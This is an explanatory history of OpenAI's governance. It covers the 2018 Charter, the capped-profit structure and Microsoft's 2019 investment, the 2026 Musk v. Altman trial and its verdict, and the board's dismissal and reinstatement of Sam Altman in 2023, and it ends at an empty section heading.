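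OpenAI said publicly that Musk left because Tesla's growing focus on AI gave him a conflict of interest, Kahn reported. This was true but left out the main disagreements, over who would control OpenAI and whether it had any chance against Google. OpenAI lost its largest donor when Musk left, but his departure also ended a deadlock, because the remaining founders could now design a company without having to decide how much of it he would own.

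### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it meant to follow, in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real* (2018) covered it on 10 April. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". The published Charter differs considerably from OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015.

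| Subject | Founding announcement, 2015 | Charter, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Free of any need to make a financial return | Expects to need "substantial resources" and to manage conflicts of interest among "employees and stakeholders" |
| Whom OpenAI serves | "Everyone rather than shareholders" | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity |
| Publishing | Strong encouragement to publish | Most research published for now, but less in future for safety and security reasons |
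| Rivals | No promise to give way to them | A promise to stop competing with a safe project that is close to AGI |

The founders wrote the Charter so that it would allow a company with investors. It does not say that OpenAI must stay a nonprofit, and a fiduciary duty to humanity is compatible with owing money to shareholders as long as humanity comes first. They also wrote that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because work on policy and safety alone would not be enough. This gave OpenAI a reason to keep up with Google, and therefore to keep raising money.

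To limit that race, OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The reasoning behind the promise is that two labs racing to finish first may both skip safety work, since whichever stops to check a system could lose. If the lab that is behind drops out and helps, the leader can take its time. Brockman had written to Musk in January that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". To keep the promise, OpenAI would have had to give up its chance of building AGI itself.

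But OpenAI would also have judged whether a rival deserved its help. In 2018 the most likely leader was DeepMind, and months earlier the founders had agreed that Demis Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator, so they were very unlikely to call DeepMind value-aligned. In practice the promise applied to labs that OpenAI already trusted, and it is hard to name one that was close to AGI at the time. The promise would also have been difficult to apply if two labs were roughly level, since each could say the other should step aside.

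It is now unclear whether the promise still binds OpenAI. It did after the 2025 reorganisation, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. But the company left it out of new principles in April 2026, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported.

### An investment with a limited return

By 25 March 2018 Altman had replaced the token sale with the idea of capping investors' returns. Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing, "with a return capped at 50x" if OpenAI built an AGI that made money. They seemed willing to invest just for access to the lab. A month later she reported that investors would get equity with "a fixed maximum return" in an unusual kind of subsidiary, and that Altman wanted to raise the first round within four to six weeks, probably mostly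 from Hoffman.

Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". But on 26 December Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Employees would also receive equity with a capped return. OpenAI would negotiate a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower.

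Nobody recorded why the cap on investors' returns doubled from 50 to 100 times their investment. The two figures may have been meant for different investors, since large companies that want access to a lab will accept a lower return than a venture fund that wants a profit. OpenAI justified the higher figure by citing the risk its first investors were taking.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. The table below shows the cap's effect, depending on what the same stake would have earned in an ordinary company.

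| Return without a cap | Investor receives, 50 times cap | Investor receives, 100 times cap | Nonprofit receives, 100 times cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $800 million | $500 million | $800 million | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | $19 billion |

The nonprofit gains nothing from the cap until a stake has returned 100 times the original investment. Reaching that in ten years requires growth of about 58% a year. Any further return on the stake goes to the nonprofit, so the cap matters very little if the company is moderately successful and enormously if it takes over much of the economy.

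Five days before the announcement, Altman had sent Musk a draft that was franker in places. The draft said that OpenAI had not been able to raise "that much money as a nonprofit", and that the founders had considered an ordinary for-profit but feared giving up the mission. The published version said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. It also omitted a remark that OpenAI was open to earning licensing revenue before it built AGI, and added a warning that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

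Musk's only comment was to ask Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI says it offered Musk equity several times and he declined.

### Who controlled the company

The nonprofit ran the company as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. They signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

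The nonprofit's board had eight members in March 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees of the company, while Hoffman, Zilis, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky and Tasha McCauley were not. Only a minority of directors, at most three of the eight, could hold a financial stake at any one time. Those with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including any decision on payouts.

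These rules dealt with much of what had gone wrong in 2017. No founder could appoint a majority of the board, and owning more of the company did not give anyone more votes. Brockman and Sutskever had also confessed that the prospect of equity made them careless about control. The rules addressed this by barring directors with equity from voting on the questions it was most likely to affect.

The rules covered financial interests better than other kinds. A director without equity might still owe his job to the chief executive or have ties to an investor. Hoffman's charitable foundation, for example, was one of the first investors, along with the venture firm Khosla Ventures. The rules would work only if the board could recognise a conflict and was willing to act against the people paying for the lab's computers.

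### Microsoft's $1 billion

Microsoft had turned down an earlier request from OpenAI. In June 2017, Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for OpenAI's Dota project, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, wanted the publicity but wrote that he would not "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI instead paid for computers from Google, the company it had been founded to counter.

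Relations with Microsoft were no better in January 2018, when its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" and feared that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". When he heard about the plan for a commercial arm that March, he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, since he couldn't imagine they had paid to gather researchers for a "closed, for profit thing".

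Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates. He had been "highly dismissive" while AI labs were competing at games, but then Google used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), the email exchange that a court later released with long redactions, describes Microsoft's attempt to reproduce BERT, a Google model for processing text. Google had published the design, but Microsoft's infrastructure was so poor that training the largest version took about six months. Google had built BERT at least six months before Microsoft began, so it had a year to put the model into its products and start on bigger ones.

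Scott could see the results in Google's search engine and in Gmail's auto-complete, which was "getting scarily good". He was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this". Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

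Confino (2024) overstates the importance of this exchange by describing it as the start of Microsoft's AI investment, because Altman was already working in December 2018 on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. But the email is good evidence of why Microsoft was now willing to pay. Microsoft feared Google, and the same fear had led OpenAI to look for money.

Microsoft announced the $1 billion investment on 22 July 2019, and each side got several things from it:

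- OpenAI got cash, although Altman expected to spend most of it on computing power, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Much of the money would therefore return to Microsoft.
- Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies", in the words of the announcement by OpenAI (2019). The two companies would also develop new supercomputers together.
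- Microsoft got a stake that Brockman called "significant but not majority", and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not used.
- Microsoft could invest a second billion if it wished. It also gained approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners and any merger.

The investors' approval rights went further than the public announcement suggested. Decisions such as reorganising the company needed the consent of limited partners who had supplied a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of it. On those figures, all the other investors together had put in less than $180 million. Microsoft could block any of these decisions even if, as Brockman said, it owned less than half of the company. It could not appoint the nonprofit's board or give it orders, but the board could no longer reorganise the company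 without Microsoft's consent.

One of these rights affected the Charter. During the negotiations, Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was the promise to merge with and assist a safer rival. According to a New Yorker account quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed to this demand, but in June Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he said. The New Yorker reports that Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

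The internal memo that GeekWire describes supports Amodei's account of the provision, though not necessarily of the conversation. Eighty per cent is an exaggeration, since OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped a rival without merging with it. But a merger was the most reliable way to end a race, and OpenAI now needed permission to merge from a company that had invested to catch up with Google.

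Microsoft's commercial rights under the deal would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, a condition that Willison (2026) traces to the words "pre-AGI technologies" in the 2019 announcement. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission.

In 2016, Musk thought it was worth more than $50 million for OpenAI not to look as if it worked for Microsoft, and the lab kept the right to leave its Microsoft deal at any time. By 2019, it had agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. The pressure that Karpathy had predicted came later. Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, noted in 2022 that the goal people in the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had said reaching it was important for Microsoft's continued investment.

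### Whether the cap was a real limit

On 14 July 2019, eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote to Nadella that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably meaning their market value, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would profit mainly through Azure, its cloud service. The cap did not apply to Azure's revenue.

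Alex Irpan, an AI researcher, made a similar comparison in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), a reaction he wrote in 2019 and published later. He said a hundredfold return was roughly what people get from investing early in a very successful company. Investors who would be delighted with such a return have no reason to behave differently because returns beyond it are capped. Until they reach the cap, they want the same things as other investors, and they may be in more of a hurry, since a fixed maximum return is worth more the sooner they receive it.

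OpenAI defended the cap by arguing that AGI would be worth "orders of magnitude" more than any cap, so even a hundredfold return would leave most of the value to the nonprofit. It added a safety argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that a capped company would have less reason to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. An investor who has already earned the maximum gains nothing when the company takes risks to earn more.

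A high cap was also easier to justify in 2019 than it looks now. An investor who expected either a hundredfold return or a total loss needed a 1% chance of success to break even on average. With a cap of 50 times the investment, they would have needed a 2% chance. Musk, who knew the lab better than most investors did, had put the chance at zero.

Later caps were much lower, as OpenAI had said they would be. OpenAI refused to disclose Microsoft's multiple in 2019, but a Microsoft board memo of January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls that figure a target. It is about seven times the investment, a limit that a very successful technology company can easily reach. But a footnote provided for the amount to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which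 would double it in about four years.

The cap was too high to limit the first investors' returns in any ordinary success, but it gave the nonprofit a claim on the profits from the extreme success that the founders expected. That claim began to matter once OpenAI became valuable enough for such success to look possible. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, and needed Microsoft's consent because the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft a veto over changes to the company's structure.

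## The 2026 trial over OpenAI's change of form

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, six years after he left its board and a year after he founded a competitor, xAI. He argued that Altman and Brockman had promised to keep the lab a nonprofit and had broken that promise in order to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026, and for three weeks lawyers questioned witnesses about what the founders had wanted and told one another. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide who was right.

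### What Musk claimed and wanted

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, leaving his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient accepts a duty to use it for that purpose. Musk argued that his roughly $38 million had created such a duty. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit one has no fair right to, and Musk's claim concerned the wealth he said Altman and Brockman had gained. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. In the *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025), his lawyers wrote that OpenAI was "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft".

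OpenAI's nonprofit still existed and owned about a quarter of the company. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. But OpenAI valued the nonprofit's share at about $130 billion in January 2026, nearly a thousand times what donors had given it. The stronger part of Musk's complaint was about the nonprofit's say over the work it exists to do, because a charity can lose that say even as it grows rich.

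Musk changed his mind about who should receive the damages. In January 2026 he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay him between $79 billion and $134 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reported. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, traced the higher figure to Musk's donations of $38 million. It is about 3,500 times that amount. Under the 2019 cap on investors' returns, a first-round investor who put in $38 million could have received at most $3.8 billion.

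In an April court filing, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that Musk's January request would have required its nonprofit to pay him. By then Musk had changed his demands. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted up to $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, according to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI called the change in demands a "legal ambush". The new demands fitted his accusation that others had robbed a charity much better than a request for the charity to pay him. But Musk made them only weeks before the trial, so they are weak evidence that he had sued for the charity's sake.

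### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI (2025) had asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to decide the case without a trial, arguing that there was no charitable trust for Musk to enforce and that he had no standing, or legal right to bring the claim. At the trial, its lawyers said that his donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). They denied that anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said Musk knew about the plans for a company, lost interest when he could not control it, and sued once he had a competing business.

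Two statements the judge made before the trial are compatible, although they seemed to favor different sides. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because Musk had "not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 she said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure (Scarcella, 2026). To stop a company from acting before trial, a plaintiff must usually show that he will probably win, but to get a trial he only needs to show that a jury could reasonably decide the facts either way.

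Musk had a commercial reason to sue. The remedies he wanted would have crippled xAI's main rival. He had also sued OpenAI and Apple in Texas, and in June 2026 he lost a ruling in a separate case against OpenAI about trade secrets and hiring, The Next Web (2026) reported. A competitor can still have a valid complaint. Musk's motive is a reason to treat his memory with caution, and it may explain why he waited until 2024 to sue, but it is not evidence of whether the founders made him a promise.

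### The testimony about 2017–2019

Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit company but objected to Altman and Brockman "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). This distinction makes sense in principle, because a small company that earns money for a charity is very different from one that takes over the charity's work. But it is hard to see how Musk's own plan of September 2017 would have left the charity in charge. Under that plan, a new company would have become the main organisation, he would have chosen most of its directors, and the nonprofit would have survived only "in some form".

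Musk also testified that he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and refused him a fair share of the equity, according to Daily Journal. This sounds more like a dispute between business partners than a defence of a charity.

Altman said the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are". AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he felt Musk had "abandoned us" and put the company in a very difficult position. Musk's side argued that Altman had reaffirmed a founding agreement in a 2017 email, in which he told Musk he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The email is weak evidence of a lasting promise because Altman wrote it just after talks about forming a company had collapsed, when Musk had told the others to continue as a nonprofit or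 leave.

Much of the trial was about whether Altman is honest. Molo, Musk's lawyer, reminded jurors that OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, and told them that if they did not believe him, the defendants "cannot win". Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". Both lawyers exaggerated, since most of OpenAI's case about 2017 rests on emails that Altman did not write, and Brockman's private notes support parts of Musk's account.

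Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. Microsoft's lawyer used his closing argument to keep the company out of the quarrel between Musk and Altman. Nadella's emails from June 2019, which express worry about Google's lead, are probably better evidence of Microsoft's motives than his recollections seven years later.

Shivon Zilis's messages from 2017 and 2018 are valuable for the same reason. She wrote them to keep Musk informed, long before the lawsuit. In March and April 2018, she told him that OpenAI planned to offer investors a capped profit in return for their money, which makes it difficult for him to argue that the others changed the lab's form without his knowledge.

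### Brockman's notes

Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's journal, especially an August 2017 note in which Brockman compared the two legal forms and asked what would take him to $1 billion. The 11% stake that he and Sutskever proposed for themselves that year would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. At the trial, Brockman revealed that his stake was worth about $30 billion, roughly 3.5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time.

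The note shows that Brockman wanted to be rich and connected this with the choice of legal form. The size of his stake adds little evidence about his motives, because nobody in 2017 could have known how much OpenAI would be worth. The note also doesn't show that he would have preferred a nonprofit if he had not cared about money, since he already believed that donations would be too small.

Musk's lawyers also used the notes to argue that Brockman had deceived Musk. OpenAI accused them of cherry-picking and published longer extracts on 16 January 2026, the day after the judge sent the case to trial. OpenAI was right about the notes on a September 2017 call. The lawyers' filing quoted Musk as insisting that OpenAI remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor", but left out the words that followed, "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The lawyers acknowledged that the founders had discussed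 a for-profit arm, but the omission hid that Musk was planning one himself and wanted to "make this happen as quickly as possible".

Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017 are harder to interpret. He wrote that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were running a public benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as worry about concealing a plan. OpenAI replied that Musk was demanding a commitment to the nonprofit at the time, and that Brockman was explaining why they should not give one. OpenAI's reading fits the words better, since Brockman was warning himself against making a promise he might break.

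Another line in Brockman's notes is more damaging to him. He wrote that Musk would "correctly" be able to say they "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still hoped for a company, "just without him". Musk's lawyers left out the last three words when they quoted it. Brockman had just written that he couldn't see them converting OpenAI "without a very nasty fight", so he seems to have been imagining what Musk would say if they did. Even so, he expected the accusation to be correct. OpenAI answers that Brockman's preference for a company "was not a secret" from Musk. That may be true, but the notes suggest that he was hiding his wish to have one without Musk.

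The missing words suggest that Musk's objection would have been to his own exclusion, and they also make Brockman look less candid. OpenAI acknowledges that its leaders privately considered removing Musk from the board that month. They did not remove him, and Brockman recorded that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

OpenAI also quoted selectively. It cut text from the middle of the November extract, marking the gap, and left out the August line about a billion dollars.

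Brockman came closest to misleading Musk on 31 January 2018, when he wrote that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit", but Zilis told Musk about the plan for capped returns less than eight weeks later. Brockman may have been less than honest with Musk that winter, but this can't be what persuaded Musk to give OpenAI most of his money, because Musk's direct donations had apparently ended about six months before Brockman wrote the November notes.

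### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, nine advisory jurors found unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had filed his claims too late. Their verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed on 5 August 2024, so OpenAI had to show that the harm he complained of occurred before 5 August 2021. Its lawyers said that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that OpenAI created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit cap. But Microsoft's return was still capped after that deal, and OpenAI did not abolish the caps until its recapitalisation in October 2025.

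The first question on the verdict form was about timing, and the jurors answered only that one. A juror who thought OpenAI had broken its promise in 2019, with Musk's knowledge, would have given the same answer as one who thought there had never been a promise. The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission. Even a full verdict would have settled only the narrower question of whether OpenAI owed a legal duty because of one donor's gifts. The founders also made public statements to recruits and to the world in 2015, and they could have broken their word to those people without breaching any trust that Musk could enforce.

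Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". The verdict supports this only on timing, where the jurors must have rejected Musk's account. No court has found that Altman and Brockman stole a charity, but Musk wrote that there was "no question" they had and called the outcome "a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

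Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In mid-June, The Next Web still described the appeal as planned. His lawyers may be waiting for the rest of the case to finish, because a party in federal court usually needs a final judgment on all of its claims before it can appeal. In July, Musk won an order that could lead Gonzalez Rogers to consider his separate claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law, though she had been sceptical of those claims (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

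An appeal on the charity claims would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported this finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

### Three readings of 2017–2019

The court did not decide why the founders changed OpenAI's form. The documents support three explanations to different degrees.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
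|---|---|---|
| OpenAI needed capital | Sutskever's hardware forecasts of 2017; Brockman's report in January 2018 that funders would much rather invest than donate | Brockman's note that more money would not speed up the work in late 2017; the founders' refusal of a $1 billion budget at Tesla |
| The founders wanted personal gain | Brockman's billion-dollar note; his and Sutskever's admission that the prospect of equity had made them careless about control; Musk's wish for $80 billion to build a city on Mars | Brockman and Sutskever's decision to object to Musk's terms, which put their own stakes at risk |
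| The founders fought over control | Zilis's summary of August 2017; Musk's request for four of seven board seats; the "Honest Thoughts" email | The founders' search for investors after Musk had left, when the fight with him was over |

The struggle for control best explains why the founders didn't create a company in 2017 and why OpenAI didn't join Tesla. In both cases, the other founders could have had more money by giving Musk more power, and they refused. But the struggle can't explain why they created a company in 2019, a year after Musk resigned.

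The need for capital explains that decision much better. OpenAI was not about to run out of money at the end of 2018, so the founders were acting on a forecast of future need, which Musk shared. His emails are some of the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that a pure nonprofit could not compete with Google.

Personal gain is the hardest motive to measure, because the equity that made OpenAI's leaders rich also helped the lab compete for staff. OpenAI was already losing people over pay, so its leaders had reason to offer shares even if they wanted none for themselves. The prospect of wealth probably made a for-profit company more attractive to Brockman, but in November 2017 he still ranked a well-funded nonprofit ahead of quitting.

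## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, 2023

At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit told Sam Altman that it had dismissed him as chief executive. It could legally do this because, under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit ran the company and investors had no vote on who led it. The structure was meant to let people with no financial stake overrule those who had one. The first time they tried, nearly all the staff and the largest investor opposed them. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

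### How four directors came to have a majority

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three could not outvote the employees, so they needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman.

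Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", as he put it in a deposition in October 2025. He got one in 2023, after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, had left. Four votes would not have been a majority on the earlier board of nine. Hoffman's position had become awkward because he had co-founded a rival lab, Inflection. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes an October 2022 message in which Sutskever wrote that he "felt betrayed" by Hoffman's role in the rival lab.

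The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They did not consult Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Murati warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but the directors gave no example.

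### The case against Altman

The examples came out later, mostly through Musk's lawsuit. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes Sutskever's testimony that he spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". His deposition seven months earlier was a little different. In it, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not planned it because it "didn't seem feasible". He compiled his 52-page memo after the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. There is good evidence that Sutskever worried about Altman for a year, but less that he spent the year investigating him systematically.

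Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them. Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people named in the memo. In 2025 he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

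Murati has not withdrawn her complaints, though. In recorded testimony, she said Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

McCauley confirmed six incidents that had influenced her, according to Heath:

- Altman had told the board that a safety panel had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model, which she counted as a misrepresentation.
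- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the panel's review.
- He had reportedly misstated the legal department's advice on whether a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review.
- He had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT.
- He had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had misreported McCauley's own opinion of Toner.

Toner added that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, although he was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. In April 2023 Altman had proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner thought that the conflict did not meet the test the directors had agreed on, and that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove someone who had begun to supervise them more actively.

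Altman disputes this account. He described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. At the trial, he defended himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government.

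None of the incidents alone would obviously justify dismissing a successful chief executive, and Toner testified that no single act had led to the decision. The directors based their case on the incidents taken together. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they can't rely on him, they have the power to overrule the company but no way of knowing when they should. This is a good reason to remove someone, but it is hard to explain to staff who see him running a very successful business.

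### Toner's paper

The misreported opinion grew out of a paper that Toner had co-written for her research centre in October 2023. The paper examined how a company can show that it means what it says about safety, for example by giving something up. It contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among competitors, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, Claude.

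Sutskever testified that he found the paper a strange thing for an OpenAI director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". At one point he told Altman that he supported removing Toner from the board. Altman then told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed, which was false, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

A director whose first duty is to humanity may have good reason to praise a competitor for being careful, even if the praise looks disloyal to an executive trying to beat that competitor. The paper can't have been the original cause of the dismissal, since Sutskever had been thinking about dismissing Altman since 2022, but it may have affected the timing. Without Toner, employees would have held three of the five board seats, and the outside directors would have had little chance of stopping Altman from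 choosing their successors.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors had removed Brockman from the board but wanted to keep him as an employee. He resigned on Friday night, as did the head of research and a handful of others. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. The lawyers were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday.

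That weekend, OpenAI's directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as "a lot more supportive". Toner called this false. According to Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not arranged the call and that the others had not supported a merger. Lopatto, who reported from the courtroom, wrote that Toner said at the trial that they had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive, which she called "an option worth considering". Both of her statements can be true, since directors with few options may consider a plan they don't much like.

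A merger with Anthropic would have resembled the help that the Charter promised to a safer rival, though nobody is reported to have made that argument at the time. Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger with the approval rights that had angered Amodei in 2019.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday night. The board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to come.

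On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The count later passed 750. Murati's name came first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever also signed because, he said in his deposition, "I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

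Venture investors were meanwhile considering legal action. Fortune (2023) reported that one of their firms, which it did not name, had helped draft the letter. If so, the letter was not purely a staff initiative, although nobody could have forced 747 people to sign it.

On Tuesday the two sides negotiated over who would replace the directors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Altman texted its executives to ask whether particular candidates were acceptable. Nadella replied "No" to one, and Scott replied "Strong strong no" to another. Altman finally proposed D'Angelo, technology executive Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Altman said he would accept it.

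Nadella told the court that he had suggested "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Before the dismissal, the old board had considered four AI safety researchers for its empty seats, but none of them joined the new board.

The outgoing directors won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and Taylor was to oversee an investigation into the dismissal. Taylor testified that the old board had technically appointed the new one, which is true, but the old board had little freedom to choose differently. McCauley doubted that Taylor could judge Altman impartially, since Altman had recommended Taylor for the board months before.

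### Why the directors gave way

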